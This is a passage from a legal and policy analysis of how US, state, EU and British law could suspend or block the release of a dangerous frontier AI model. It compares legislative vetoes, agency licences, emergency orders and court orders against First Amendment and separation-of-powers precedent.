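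Content-based restrictions must usually pass strict scrutiny, the second standard in the table, though the government can sometimes meet it. In the TikTok case at the federal appeals court in Washington, Ginsburg's majority opinion upheld the law even assuming strict scrutiny applied, while Srinivasan thought the lower standard was enough (Ginsburg and Srinivasan, 2024).

Mark and Scher also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A non-profit wanted to teach two designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on this training because even peaceful help could free up the groups' resources for violence. The Court did not require proof that either group was planning an attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could support blocking a model that helps people make biological weapons, though they doubt that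 every court would accept more abstract fears about losing control of AI.

The analogy is imperfect because the law in *Holder* restricted only speech coordinated with listed groups, so anyone could still write independently about the same subjects. A block on Model M would withhold it from everybody, including students who wanted help with an essay. If the developer planned to sell access, a judge would probably ask why a filter on the dangerous answers wasn't enough. The government would have a better reply if the developer planned to publish the weights, because users could remove the filter.

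Opponents of AI regulation expect courts to strike down most content-based rules. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* (2026) contends that most current proposals would fail strict scrutiny, including bans on AI companions for children and on expert advice from AI. Those bans would restrict a lot of ordinary conversation. A block on Model M's release would be much more likely to survive than they would if it were supported by evidence that the model had helped testers fix a failed step in growing a pathogen.

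### When the information itself is dangerous

The third standard in the table is the hardest to meet. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart, whose separate opinion courts often quote, would have allowed an injunction only if publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A 1 per cent chance that Model M would contribute to an attack is far too low to meet that standard.

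In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a judge blocked *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He feared that the article could help another country build a bomb sooner and that nobody could undo the mistake of allowing it. His order lasted about six months, until a newspaper published a letter containing similar information and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether he had been right.

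Mark and Scher pointed out in September 2025 that the government in 1979 already had proof of what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 gave the government evidence that AI can hack autonomously, but not that it could cause mass deaths. The bomb case also shows how quickly a block can lose its purpose. If a foreign developer published the weights of an equally capable model, a judge would have little reason to keep Model M off the market.

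A court is more likely to apply these precedents to research than to a commercial product. If Model M's developer also wanted to publish a paper on how it trained the model, an order blocking the paper would be a prior restraint on scientific writing. The Commerce Department would be wise to confine its order to the model.

### The 45-day review under *Freedman v. Maryland*

A licensing system can be constitutional with less proof of danger if its procedures protect speakers. Ronald Freedman, a cinema manager in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the state made the exhibitor go to court to challenge a ban and set no time limit for the judges. The Court required the censor to go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, any ban before the ruling to be brief and fixed in length, and the court to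 decide promptly.

Later cases suggest how short the delay must be. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago system that could take 50 to 57 days before the city had to go to court. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Court gave customs officials 14 days to start a case over imported material and the trial court 60 days to finish it. The 45-day wait for Model M is close enough to Chicago's to raise concern. But testing a frontier model takes longer than watching a film, and Congress could strengthen its case by collecting evidence of how long the tests take.

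If developers may release their models unless the government objects, the 45-day review at least ends on a fixed date, 15 April 2027. A system that required approval but set no deadline would fail *Freedman*, because the Commerce Department could block a release indefinitely by never answering.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 14 April, at the end of the 45 days, under a power like the one in the FRONTIER Act. The order could last until 29 May, 89 days after the developer gave notice, without a judge reviewing the evidence. If the Secretary then made the order final, the developer would have to sue and show that the decision was arbitrary. Under *Freedman*, the government should have to go to court itself, and much sooner.

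Anthropic's draft would meet the requirement most easily, because the department would have to persuade a judge before blocking a release. Congress could also keep the 45-day review but require the department to sue by 15 April and the court to rule by 15 May. If either missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

Congress might not need all these safeguards. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), three justices said that a city licensing adult businesses did not have to start the lawsuit, partly because it was not judging particular material and the businesses had strong reason to sue. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a content-neutral permit system does not need the *Freedman* procedures. Mark and Scher expect AI licensing to be lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. Their prediction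 is reasonable for a carefully written law, but the FRONTIER Act would give developers only some of these protections. A sponsor who can't predict whether a court will consider safety tests content-neutral should include all of them.

### Blocking a model for its politics

Suppose instead that the Secretary blocks Model M because its answers are too critical of the President. That would be viewpoint discrimination, which courts almost never allow, even within a category of speech that the government may otherwise restrict. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a city could not single out for punishment those insults likely to start a fight that expressed particular prejudices.

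The possibility of political censorship is also the best reason for courts to protect AI output. The EFF, a digital rights group, warned in August 2025 that without such protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Bambauer's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* gives a similar example, a ban on ChatGPT output critical of a governor. These examples make it hard to believe that chatbot answers fall entirely outside the First Amendment, but they are much weaker arguments against a safety order that would apply equally to left-wing and right-wing models.

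A vote by elected politicians makes it harder to prove that safety is the real reason for an order. The clause letting one chamber disapprove any release gives members no standard to apply. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a permit system that gave a mayor nearly unlimited discretion over newspaper racks, because such discretion can hide censorship. The clause could be challenged on the same ground even if the House had never voted against a model.

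A joint resolution would avoid the legislative veto problem but could still look politically motivated. The developer's lawyers could cite what members said about their votes in speeches, fundraising emails and interviews. Courts treat a neutral-looking law as content-based if the government adopted it out of disagreement with a message. But in *O'Brien*, the Supreme Court held that a few members' statements about a law were not enough reason to strike it down. The Court was again wary of examining Congress's motives in TikTok's case, though that law had passed by wide margins, 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate.

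If a resolution against Model M passed the House by 220 votes to 215, and ten of its supporters had complained about the model's politics, the government would struggle to show that the resolution would have passed for safety reasons alone. A Commerce Secretary can have political motives too, but a court could check the Secretary's reasons if they were set out in written findings.

Officials can also pressure a developer without issuing an order. In his June executive order on voluntary reviews, Trump expressly denied creating a licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's actions amount to one in practice. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten private companies to suppress views the officials dislike. If Commerce officials threatened the developer with export controls unless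 Model M became friendlier to the President, the developer could sue, though doing so would risk the department's goodwill.

In a post quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, asked who outside the AI companies could bring such a case. Customers might be able to, because they have their own right to receive information. But *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) requires a listener to show a concrete connection to the speaker. A research group with a signed contract to use Model M from 15 April would have a much better chance than someone who only hoped to try it.

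## Single-chamber and agency vetoes in US states, the EU and Britain

The First Amendment and the right to due process bind state governments too, so a state that blocked Model M would face both objections. *INS v. Chadha*, however, binds only Congress, because it interpreted the federal procedure for making law. Each state has its own constitution, and Nebraska's provides for a legislature with only one chamber.

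Many state legislatures still have the kind of veto that Congress lost. *Unpacking State Legislative Vetoes* (Seifter and Clinger 2023, updated December 2024) found 24 states where legislators could reject or suspend an agency's rules without passing a law. Fifteen of these allowed outright rejection, seven by a vote of both chambers and eight by a joint committee. No state let one chamber reject a rule alone.

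Some legislatures rarely use their veto power. New Jersey and Ohio each vetoed one rule in about 25 years, while North Carolina's review commission blocked nearly 200 in two years, according to Clinger and Seifter's 2023 edition of the survey.

### Wisconsin and Idaho

State courts have mostly agreed with Chief Justice Burger. At least nine state high courts had rejected legislative vetoes over agency rules before Wisconsin's did so in *Tony Evers v. Howard Marklein* (2025). A committee of ten Wisconsin legislators could block rules before or after they took effect. Six members made a quorum, so as few as four votes could block a rule.

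For about three years in total, the committee had held up a ban on conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. It had also objected indefinitely to an update of the commercial building code, so the agency could not adopt the update unless the legislature passed a law authorising it. Four of the seven justices adopted Burger's test and struck down all five statutory provisions behind these powers.

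The Wisconsin court had allowed a three-month suspension in 1992 and two consecutive ones in 2020. It overruled both decisions because the state constitution makes no exception for temporary departures from the lawmaking procedure. It also struck down a review period of 30 to 60 days for every new rule, which the committee could extend or cut short. A fixed 45-day wait before every AI release would be easier to defend, since no committee would control it. But Missouri's high court rejected a 20-day committee review in 1997, so a state court could strike down even a short delay.

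Justice Brian Hagedorn, who dissented in part, complained that the majority had raised more questions than it answered about the constitutional status of agency rules. His complaint was reasonable, because if blocking a rule counts as lawmaking, writing one seems to count too, as Justice White argued in 1983.

Idaho's Supreme Court accepted White's argument in *Mead v. Arnell* (1990). The state health board had issued new rules for household sewage systems in 1985, and both chambers rejected them four years later by a resolution that did not go to the governor. The court upheld the rejection because agencies have only the rulemaking power that the legislature delegates to them, and the legislature can attach conditions to it. The court also noted that Idaho's constitution requires only bills to go to the governor, whereas the federal Constitution also requires orders, resolutions and votes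 to go to the president.

The legislature still lost the case. The veto statute applied only to rules that violated legislative intent, and the legislature had not stated in its resolution that the sewage rules did.

*Mead* would give little support to a legislature that wanted to block Model M. The court limited its decision to agency rules and said that legislators could not use a resolution to stop the Attorney General from prosecuting a statutory violation, because that would interfere with executing the law. An agency's decision to clear or suspend one company's model looks much more like executing a law than writing a rule.

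### Vetoes written into state constitutions

A legislature that loses in court can ask voters to change the constitution. According to *2025 Enrolled Joint Resolution 13* (Duchek and Kasper, 2026), six state constitutions now authorise a legislative veto over agency rules: Connecticut's (1982), Iowa's (1984), New Jersey's (1992), Nevada's (1996), Arkansas's (2014) and Idaho's (2016). Idaho's legislators sought an amendment even though *Mead* had upheld the state's veto statute, because they worried that a later court might overrule the decision. Voters rejected their first proposal in 2014 and approved the second in 2016.

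When New Jersey's high court struck down a legislative veto in 1982, legislators proposed a constitutional amendment the same day that would let either chamber veto any rule. Voters rejected it in 1985. In 1992 they approved a narrower version, which requires both chambers to agree and covers only rules that conflict with legislative intent.

Wisconsin's legislature has begun the same process. Its proposed constitutional amendment would let the two chambers, acting together, suspend any agency rule for a fixed period or indefinitely, without the governor's agreement. The amendment passed the Assembly by 52 votes to 45 and the Senate by 18 to 15 in February 2026. The next legislature must pass it again before it goes to voters.

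Idaho went further in 2023 with a law that prevents agencies from enforcing new rules until the legislature approves them. Brown (2024) reported that the state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. Under such a law, a rule requiring safety tests for AI models would have no force until legislators voted for it. Idaho's constitutional amendment, in the text published by the Idaho Legislature, covers "any administrative rule", so it would not let legislators reject a decision about a single model.

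State courts have occasionally considered vetoes over individual decisions. In 1986, Massachusetts justices advised that a proposal to let one chamber block a radioactive waste facility would violate the separation of powers. Alabama's justices gave similar advice in 2004 about a one-chamber veto over state contracts. In 2020, Pennsylvania's high court held that a resolution by both chambers to end the governor's emergency proclamation had no legal effect. In 1982, New Jersey's high court upheld a limited veto connected to state appropriations, but a legislature has a much better claim to control its own spending than to control a product funded by a company.

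### What the state frontier AI laws allow

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, but none of these laws creates a power to veto a release. *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, describes a law that makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for each violation, which a California Legislature analysis of the bill puts at up to $1 million. If the developer of Model M released it without the required safety documents, the developer might well consider the penalty affordable.

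California and New York both considered stronger restrictions. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but later amendments removed it.

In Illinois, a legislative committee can veto agency rules, but Bullock notes that the state's AI law doesn't explicitly authorize any agency to make them. The committee therefore has no obvious way to use its veto on frontier AI, let alone on a single model. New York's financial services department can write some rules under the state's AI law, but the legislature can only comment on agency rules. California's legislature has no formal role in reviewing rules.

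A state could still create a release veto by passing a new law, unless Congress prevented it. The June 2026 discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Its definition of development included deciding, before deployment, whether a model met safety thresholds. That definition would almost certainly have covered a state agency's power to refuse permission to release Model M. The draft exempted "post-deployment activities", so a power to withdraw the model after release would have been more likely to survive.

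Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws in all three states would be "federalized". Her later rewrite would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so a strict state veto might remain in force if Congress adopted that version instead.

### Objection and withdrawal in the European Union

In the EU, the legislature can veto general AI rules, and an executive body can act against a particular model. The Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

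The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change that threshold through a delegated act, which is a regulation that amends or supplements less essential parts of a law. Under Article 97, the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can stop the change by objecting within three months. Either can extend this period by three months. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720), and the Council needs at least 20 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

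This arrangement would fail Burger's test, because one chamber can prevent a legal change without the other's agreement. It is lawful in the EU because Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly permits it. Legislation can also let either chamber revoke the Commission's delegation altogether, as Article 97 of the AI Act does.

Parliament and the Council rarely object. In 2016 Parliament voted 602 to 4 to reject detailed rules on the information that investment firms must give ordinary customers. In 2019, after Parliament had declined to object, the Council alone blocked a regulation on how cars communicate with each other. Critics thought the regulation favoured wifi over mobile networks.

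Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the Commission adopted a higher threshold that would remove Model M from the systemic-risk category. Parliament would have until about 1 June to object, or 1 September with an extension. If Parliament objected, the developer would keep its existing duties but could still release the model on 15 April.

To take Model M off the market, the Commission would use Article 93, which lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Under Article 101, a developer that fails to comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither Parliament nor the Council can veto the request, because it is not a delegated act.

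The Commission could first demand documents and evaluate Model M itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. It could also open a discussion with the developer and make any promised safety measures binding. Except in urgent cases, the developer would have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acted.

The Commission's power to stop Model M before its first release is less certain. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that the power therefore begins only on release day. On that reading, the Commission could still withdraw a hosted model but could not stop the publication of weights.

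A developer would have two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision. The lawsuit would not automatically suspend the decision, but the judges could suspend it while they considered the case. They could also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A developer that received only a "request" might first have to show that the request had binding legal effects, which should not be difficult when ignoring it can lead to a fine.

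The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. No order withdrawing a model appears to have become public in the four months since. Four months is too short to show whether the Commission is reluctant to issue one.

National regulators in Europe have already interrupted AI services under other laws. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and controls. Like the US Commerce Department in June 2026, the authority acted without a legislative vote, but it published its reasons.

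### Annulment in Britain

In Britain, one chamber of Parliament can cancel a minister's regulations. Ministers make much of the country's detailed law through statutory instruments, under powers Parliament has given them. Many of these follow the negative procedure, under which an instrument becomes or remains law unless the House of Commons or the House of Lords passes a motion to annul it within 40 days. The Statutory Instruments Act 1946 sets this period, which excludes any time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, or when both Houses are adjourned for more than four days.

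The Commons last annulled an instrument this way in 1979, when it rejected an order ending price controls on paraffin. The Lords last did so in 2000, over rules for the first elections to the Greater London Authority. Ministers typically make hundreds of these instruments a year.

The power is rarely used, largely because the government usually has a Commons majority and controls most of the chamber's time. An opposition party can propose an annulment and never get a debate before the 40 days run out. The Lords is harder for a government to control, but its unelected members are reluctant to defeat ministers on secondary legislation. After they delayed cuts to tax credits in 2015, a government review proposed removing their power to reject instruments, but ministers did not go ahead with it.

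Britain has no equivalent of *INS v. Chadha* because its courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Parliament could therefore pass a statute letting either House block Model M by name. Both Houses must already approve a minister's order banning a named terrorist organisation, so either can reject it. But Parliament has enacted no comparable procedure for AI models, and the government's AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers.

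If a future AI law used the ordinary negative procedure, the Houses would probably vote on general regulations, such as one setting how much computing power makes a model subject to testing. Annulment could also come too late, because these instruments often take effect before the 40-day annulment period ends, and annulling them does not undo anything lawfully done in the meantime. If a minister's regulation exempted Model M from testing on 1 April and the Lords annulled it on 20 April, the developer could already have published the weights.

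## Seven designs compared on one release

Suppose outside evaluators report on Sunday 21 March 2027, 20 days after the developer gave notice, that Model M could help someone with little training make a biological weapon and kill thousands of people. The developer disputes the finding and still plans to release the model on 15 April, which leaves 25 days to stop the release.

Under three of the seven designs, the developer may not release Model M until a committee, Congress or an agency approves it. Under the other four, the developer may release it unless someone blocks it in time.

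### Designs that need someone to act

The House could move fastest under a one-chamber veto. If the statute gave it 30 days from the developer's notice, it would have to vote by 31 March, and the Democrats could pass a resolution in an afternoon. But the resolution would be void under *INS v. Chadha*. The 30-day window is also a practical weakness, because an evaluators' report on 5 April would have come too late for a House vote.

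A joint resolution would be lawful but would probably come too late. Trump would have ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, so Congress would have to present it by 2 April to get an answer before the release date. Under the arms-sale procedure, a resolution introduced on 22 March could sit in a Senate committee until 1 April, which would leave both chambers about a day to pass it. A veto on 14 April would leave one day for an override. If Trump shared the evaluators' fears, Congress could skip most of these steps and enact the resolution within days. The developer could still argue that the law was a bill of attainder, but that argument would be weak if the law allowed the developer to release a repaired model.

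Under an emergency suspension power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could show the developer the evidence on 22 March, hear its reply and sign a provisional order on 1 April. The order would lapse by 16 May unless a final one replaced it. The developer would probably object that the law let the Secretary restrict its speech without requiring a judge to examine the evidence first. That challenge has a reasonable chance of succeeding if a court treats the model's answers as speech.

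If blocking the release required a court order, the Commerce Department might file its case on 29 March. Both sides' experts would have about two weeks to argue over the tests. If the judge needed longer, a temporary restraining order issued on 14 April could delay the release until 28 April. The developer would have few objections to the procedure and would focus on the evidence.

All three lawful designs depend on the Trump administration. If it did not believe the evaluators, the developer could almost certainly release Model M on 15 April.

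### Designs in which the model waits

Under a committee-approval clause, Model M would stay blocked until the committee approved it. The developer would win a lawsuit against the clause, but it could release the model only if the court struck down the ban as well as the committee's role.

Of the seven designs, only approval by statute would let the House lawfully stop Model M against the wishes of both the Senate and the President. The developer's best argument against this design would be that Congress had created a speech-licensing system with no standard and no deadline.

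An agency licence would give the developer a decision it could challenge. The agency would have to explain a refusal, and a judge could check the explanation against the evidence. If the agency never answered, Model M would stay blocked unless the statute provided otherwise. The Sanders and Casar bill includes a licensing power. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, advanced models would need approval from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before deployment, and the department could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative.

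| Design | What blocks Model M | If nobody acts | Likeliest challenge | Its prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-house veto | 218 House votes by 31 March, if all members vote | Release on 15 April | Lawmaking procedure | Almost certain to succeed |
| Committee approval | Chair does not call a vote | Model stays blocked | Lawmaking procedure | Almost certain to succeed |
| Waiting period with joint resolution | Both chambers and Trump, or a two-thirds override | Release on 15 April | Bill of attainder; free speech | Attainder weak if a fix ends the ban; speech uncertain |
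| Approval by statute | Either chamber does not pass the approval | Model stays blocked | Free speech | Serious, because there is no standard or deadline |
| Agency licence | Agency refuses, with reasons | Model stays blocked, unless the statute sets a default | Free speech; weak evidence | Poor if the standard is clear and the decision prompt |
| Emergency suspension order | Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Release on 15 April | Free speech; fair procedure | Uncertain; worse for the developer if it had notice |
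| Court order | Department applies and a judge agrees | Release on 15 April | Weak evidence | Depends on the tests |

### If the warning is wrong

Now suppose that on 20 April a second team finds that the testers accidentally gave Model M part of the answer, and everyone accepts that the model is no more dangerous than its rivals.

A judge could lift a court order within days. Under the emergency power, the developer could apply to the Secretary that afternoon and would get an answer by 4 May, 19 days after the planned release. Even if the Secretary refused, the provisional order would lapse by 16 May, 31 days after the planned release. If competitors bring out better models about every four months, Model M would lose about a quarter of its time at the front of the market to a 31-day delay.

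Congress would be much slower to correct the mistake. Lifting a ban made by joint resolution would take another law, unless the resolution set an expiry date or ended the ban once the developer proved the model safe. If Model M needed approval by statute, the false alarm could delay its release for months, because members would gain little by voting for a product that the news had recently linked to biological weapons.

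The waiting period also delays releases when nobody raises a concern. If five companies each released four models a year, a 45-day wait would add a combined 900 days of delay annually, though developers could use much of that time to finish their own tests.

### Licences modelled on drug approval

Most published proposals borrow from an existing regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026) compared the plans of three AI company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with immediate power to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded standards body, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum led by the United States.

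The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual model for a licence. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, said in 2026 that the administration was considering an order requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The White House later seemed to back away, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), which opposes the idea.

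Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on required experiments. They argue that simply copying this approach would suit frontier AI badly. Mark and Scher are more favourable, partly because the FDA deals with a company at every stage, from laboratory work to monitoring after sale, which makes late surprises less likely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests moving to approval gradually. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit evidence that a run was acceptably safe, and might eventually need permission to start one, as companies do for rocket launches.

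The obvious problem is delay. The FDA aims to review a standard new drug application within ten months of accepting it, and a priority one within six. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) supports mandatory vetting but warns that the FDA can take years. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia. Mark and Scher consider slow administrative procedure the largest obstacle to licensing AI.

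Long reviews also miss dangers. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2017 that 71 of 222 new treatments approved between 2001 and 2010 later prompted a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or another safety alert, though only three were withdrawn. That record is a good reason to monitor drugs after approval, because a company can stop selling a pill or change its label. Monitoring works for hosted models for the same reason, but not for published weights, which the developer can't recall.

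The Cato Institute (2026) objects that officials would use AI approvals to punish companies they disliked. Sexton replies that the government already has a standing veto, as the June halt of Anthropic's models showed, and that a statute would make it more predictable. He is right about predictability, but a licence would also give officials power over every release, including those they now ignore. Anthropic's June framework proposed a useful limit that would require the agency to hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standard. The developer of Model M could then point to a rival with the same test results.

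The licence's scope is also hard to define. Developers update their models almost weekly, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), whereas a drug company sells the same pill the FDA approved. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) would regulate the developer's activities as a whole, including its defences against insiders who might sabotage safety systems. That would avoid a new review for every update, but an agency would still need a way to stop Model M if it were dangerous even though its developer was generally careful.

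Any licensing office would need far more money than CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has now. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year. Bullock says the government cannot build this kind of expertise in days or even months, so it should start before a crisis.

### Fixed reviews modelled on merger notification

Merger law offers a faster model. Compute Law Blog's *Antitrust and HSR review for AI data center deals* puts the 2026 threshold for notifying a deal at $133.9 million. Officials can extend the 30-day waiting period by issuing a "second request" for more information, but they rarely do. In the 2022 fiscal year, companies reported about 3,150 deals and the agencies made 47 second requests.

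Paperwork can still grow. The App Association's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), from a trade group, reports the government's estimate that a new merger form would take an average of 105 hours to complete, up from 37. Even 105 hours would be trivial for a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, and the wait would cost it much more than the paperwork.

The American AI Security Act, a fifth bill that could keep models off the market, follows this pattern. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have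 to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

If the developer of Model M gave the NSA access on 1 March, the review would end on 31 March, or on 30 April with the extension. A false alarm could therefore delay the release by 15 days, or longer if the agency made recommendations that the developer could not carry out. Under the bill, a developer that thought the NSA's recommendations were mistaken would have to follow them or sue, whereas under merger law the government normally has to persuade a judge to stop a deal.

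The deadline protects companies from an agency that never answers, but an overworked agency could miss it and let a dangerous model through. That risk is tolerable in merger law because a court can break up a merged company years later. Congress could reduce the risk for AI by letting a developer sell access as soon as the agency misses its deadline, but requiring it to wait another 15 days before publishing the weights.

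### Audits and industry bodies

Audit-based clearance would spare the government much of the testing. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have private auditors examine large developers twice a year. A developer might therefore release Model M between audits. Sexton found a more basic gap, which is that neither the draft nor the bill requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before its public release.

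Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would fill that gap with a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. A federal agency would then need the power to overrule the body, because Congress cannot give a private organisation the final say over a company's product.

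Industry would provide most of the money. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling investments paid the agencies that rated those investments. FINRA addresses this problem by having more public governors than industry ones, but Nguyen and colleagues note a concern that public members can develop conflicts of interest too. They would fund the writing of safety standards from neutral sources and let industry pay for shared testing equipment. They also warn that the tests are still too immature to certify a model with much confidence.

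ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from a Washington advocacy group, relies less on private auditors. Government examiners would do all the work at first. Later, if enough good auditors existed, each developer would choose one and the government would assign another. Auditors' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, which would also limit the share of an auditor's income from any one developer. Two independent reports would help with Model M, because if they differed on 21 March, the Secretary would know which test to repeat.

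### Congress for the thresholds, a court for the case

Congress could also divide the work roughly as the EU does, reviewing the general rules itself and leaving decisions about individual models to an agency or a court. Unlike the EU's Parliament and Council, Congress would have to act by joint resolution.

ARI's blueprint makes nearly the same division. A statute would list five areas of risk, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the regulator could add areas but not remove any. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. A senior official could halt a dangerous model at once, but the halt would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

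With this division, members of Congress would decide what counts as too dangerous before they knew whose model was involved, which leaves less room for favouritism and lobbying. Congress would not have to vote on Model M in March. But a slow Congress may leave an outdated threshold in place. It would be better to let the agency update the threshold and give Congress 60 days to reject the change by passing a law, since a general rule can usually wait that long.

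### Drafting the power

A release veto built from the most defensible parts of these designs might read:

> The Secretary of Commerce may suspend the release of a covered model for up to seven days on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension ends unless the Secretary asks the district court within that time to extend it, and ends in any case if the court has not ruled within 30 days of the request.

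If the Secretary signed the order on 29 March, the department would have to go to court by 5 April, and the judge would have to rule by 5 May. A false alarm could delay Model M by at most 20 days unless the judge was mistaken too.

The definition of "covered model" should include a number, so that developers know in advance whether the law applies to them. ARI would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Anthropic's framework sets the computing threshold at 10²⁵ operations but also requires more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. A start-up that spent $150 million on training and had few customers could be covered by ARI's rule but not Anthropic's, although its model might be as dangerous as a larger company's.

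Computing thresholds also become outdated. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that nearly all major AI regulations assume that models improve mainly through larger initial training runs. The FRONTIER Act, in the text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, partly addresses this by also counting the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The agency should still review the threshold on a fixed schedule, as ARI recommends.

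The law should state what happens if a deadline is missed. Under the clause above, the suspension ends if the court doesn't rule in time. This protects the developer, but it could allow the release of a dangerous model if the court were overloaded. Congress should therefore require the court and the appeals court to hear these cases before their other civil cases.

The statute should name the official who signs the order. A Senate-confirmed Secretary satisfies the Constitution's appointment rules, and voters would know whom to blame for a bad decision. ARI and Anthropic would also require each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework. That officer could receive the order on Model M and answer the department's questions the same day, which matters when the suspension lasts only a week.

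A severability clause should say what remains if a court strikes down the Secretary's power. The best fallback would keep the 45-day notice period and the department's right to ask a judge for an order. The government could still stop Model M if it went to court before 15 April.

Courts should review a suspension quickly, but ARI's 72-hour limit may be too short for a complicated technical case. It would still have changed the June halt of Anthropic's models considerably, because the government would have had to go to court by the following Monday evening. A seven-day limit would give the department time to repeat a doubtful test before putting the case to a judge.
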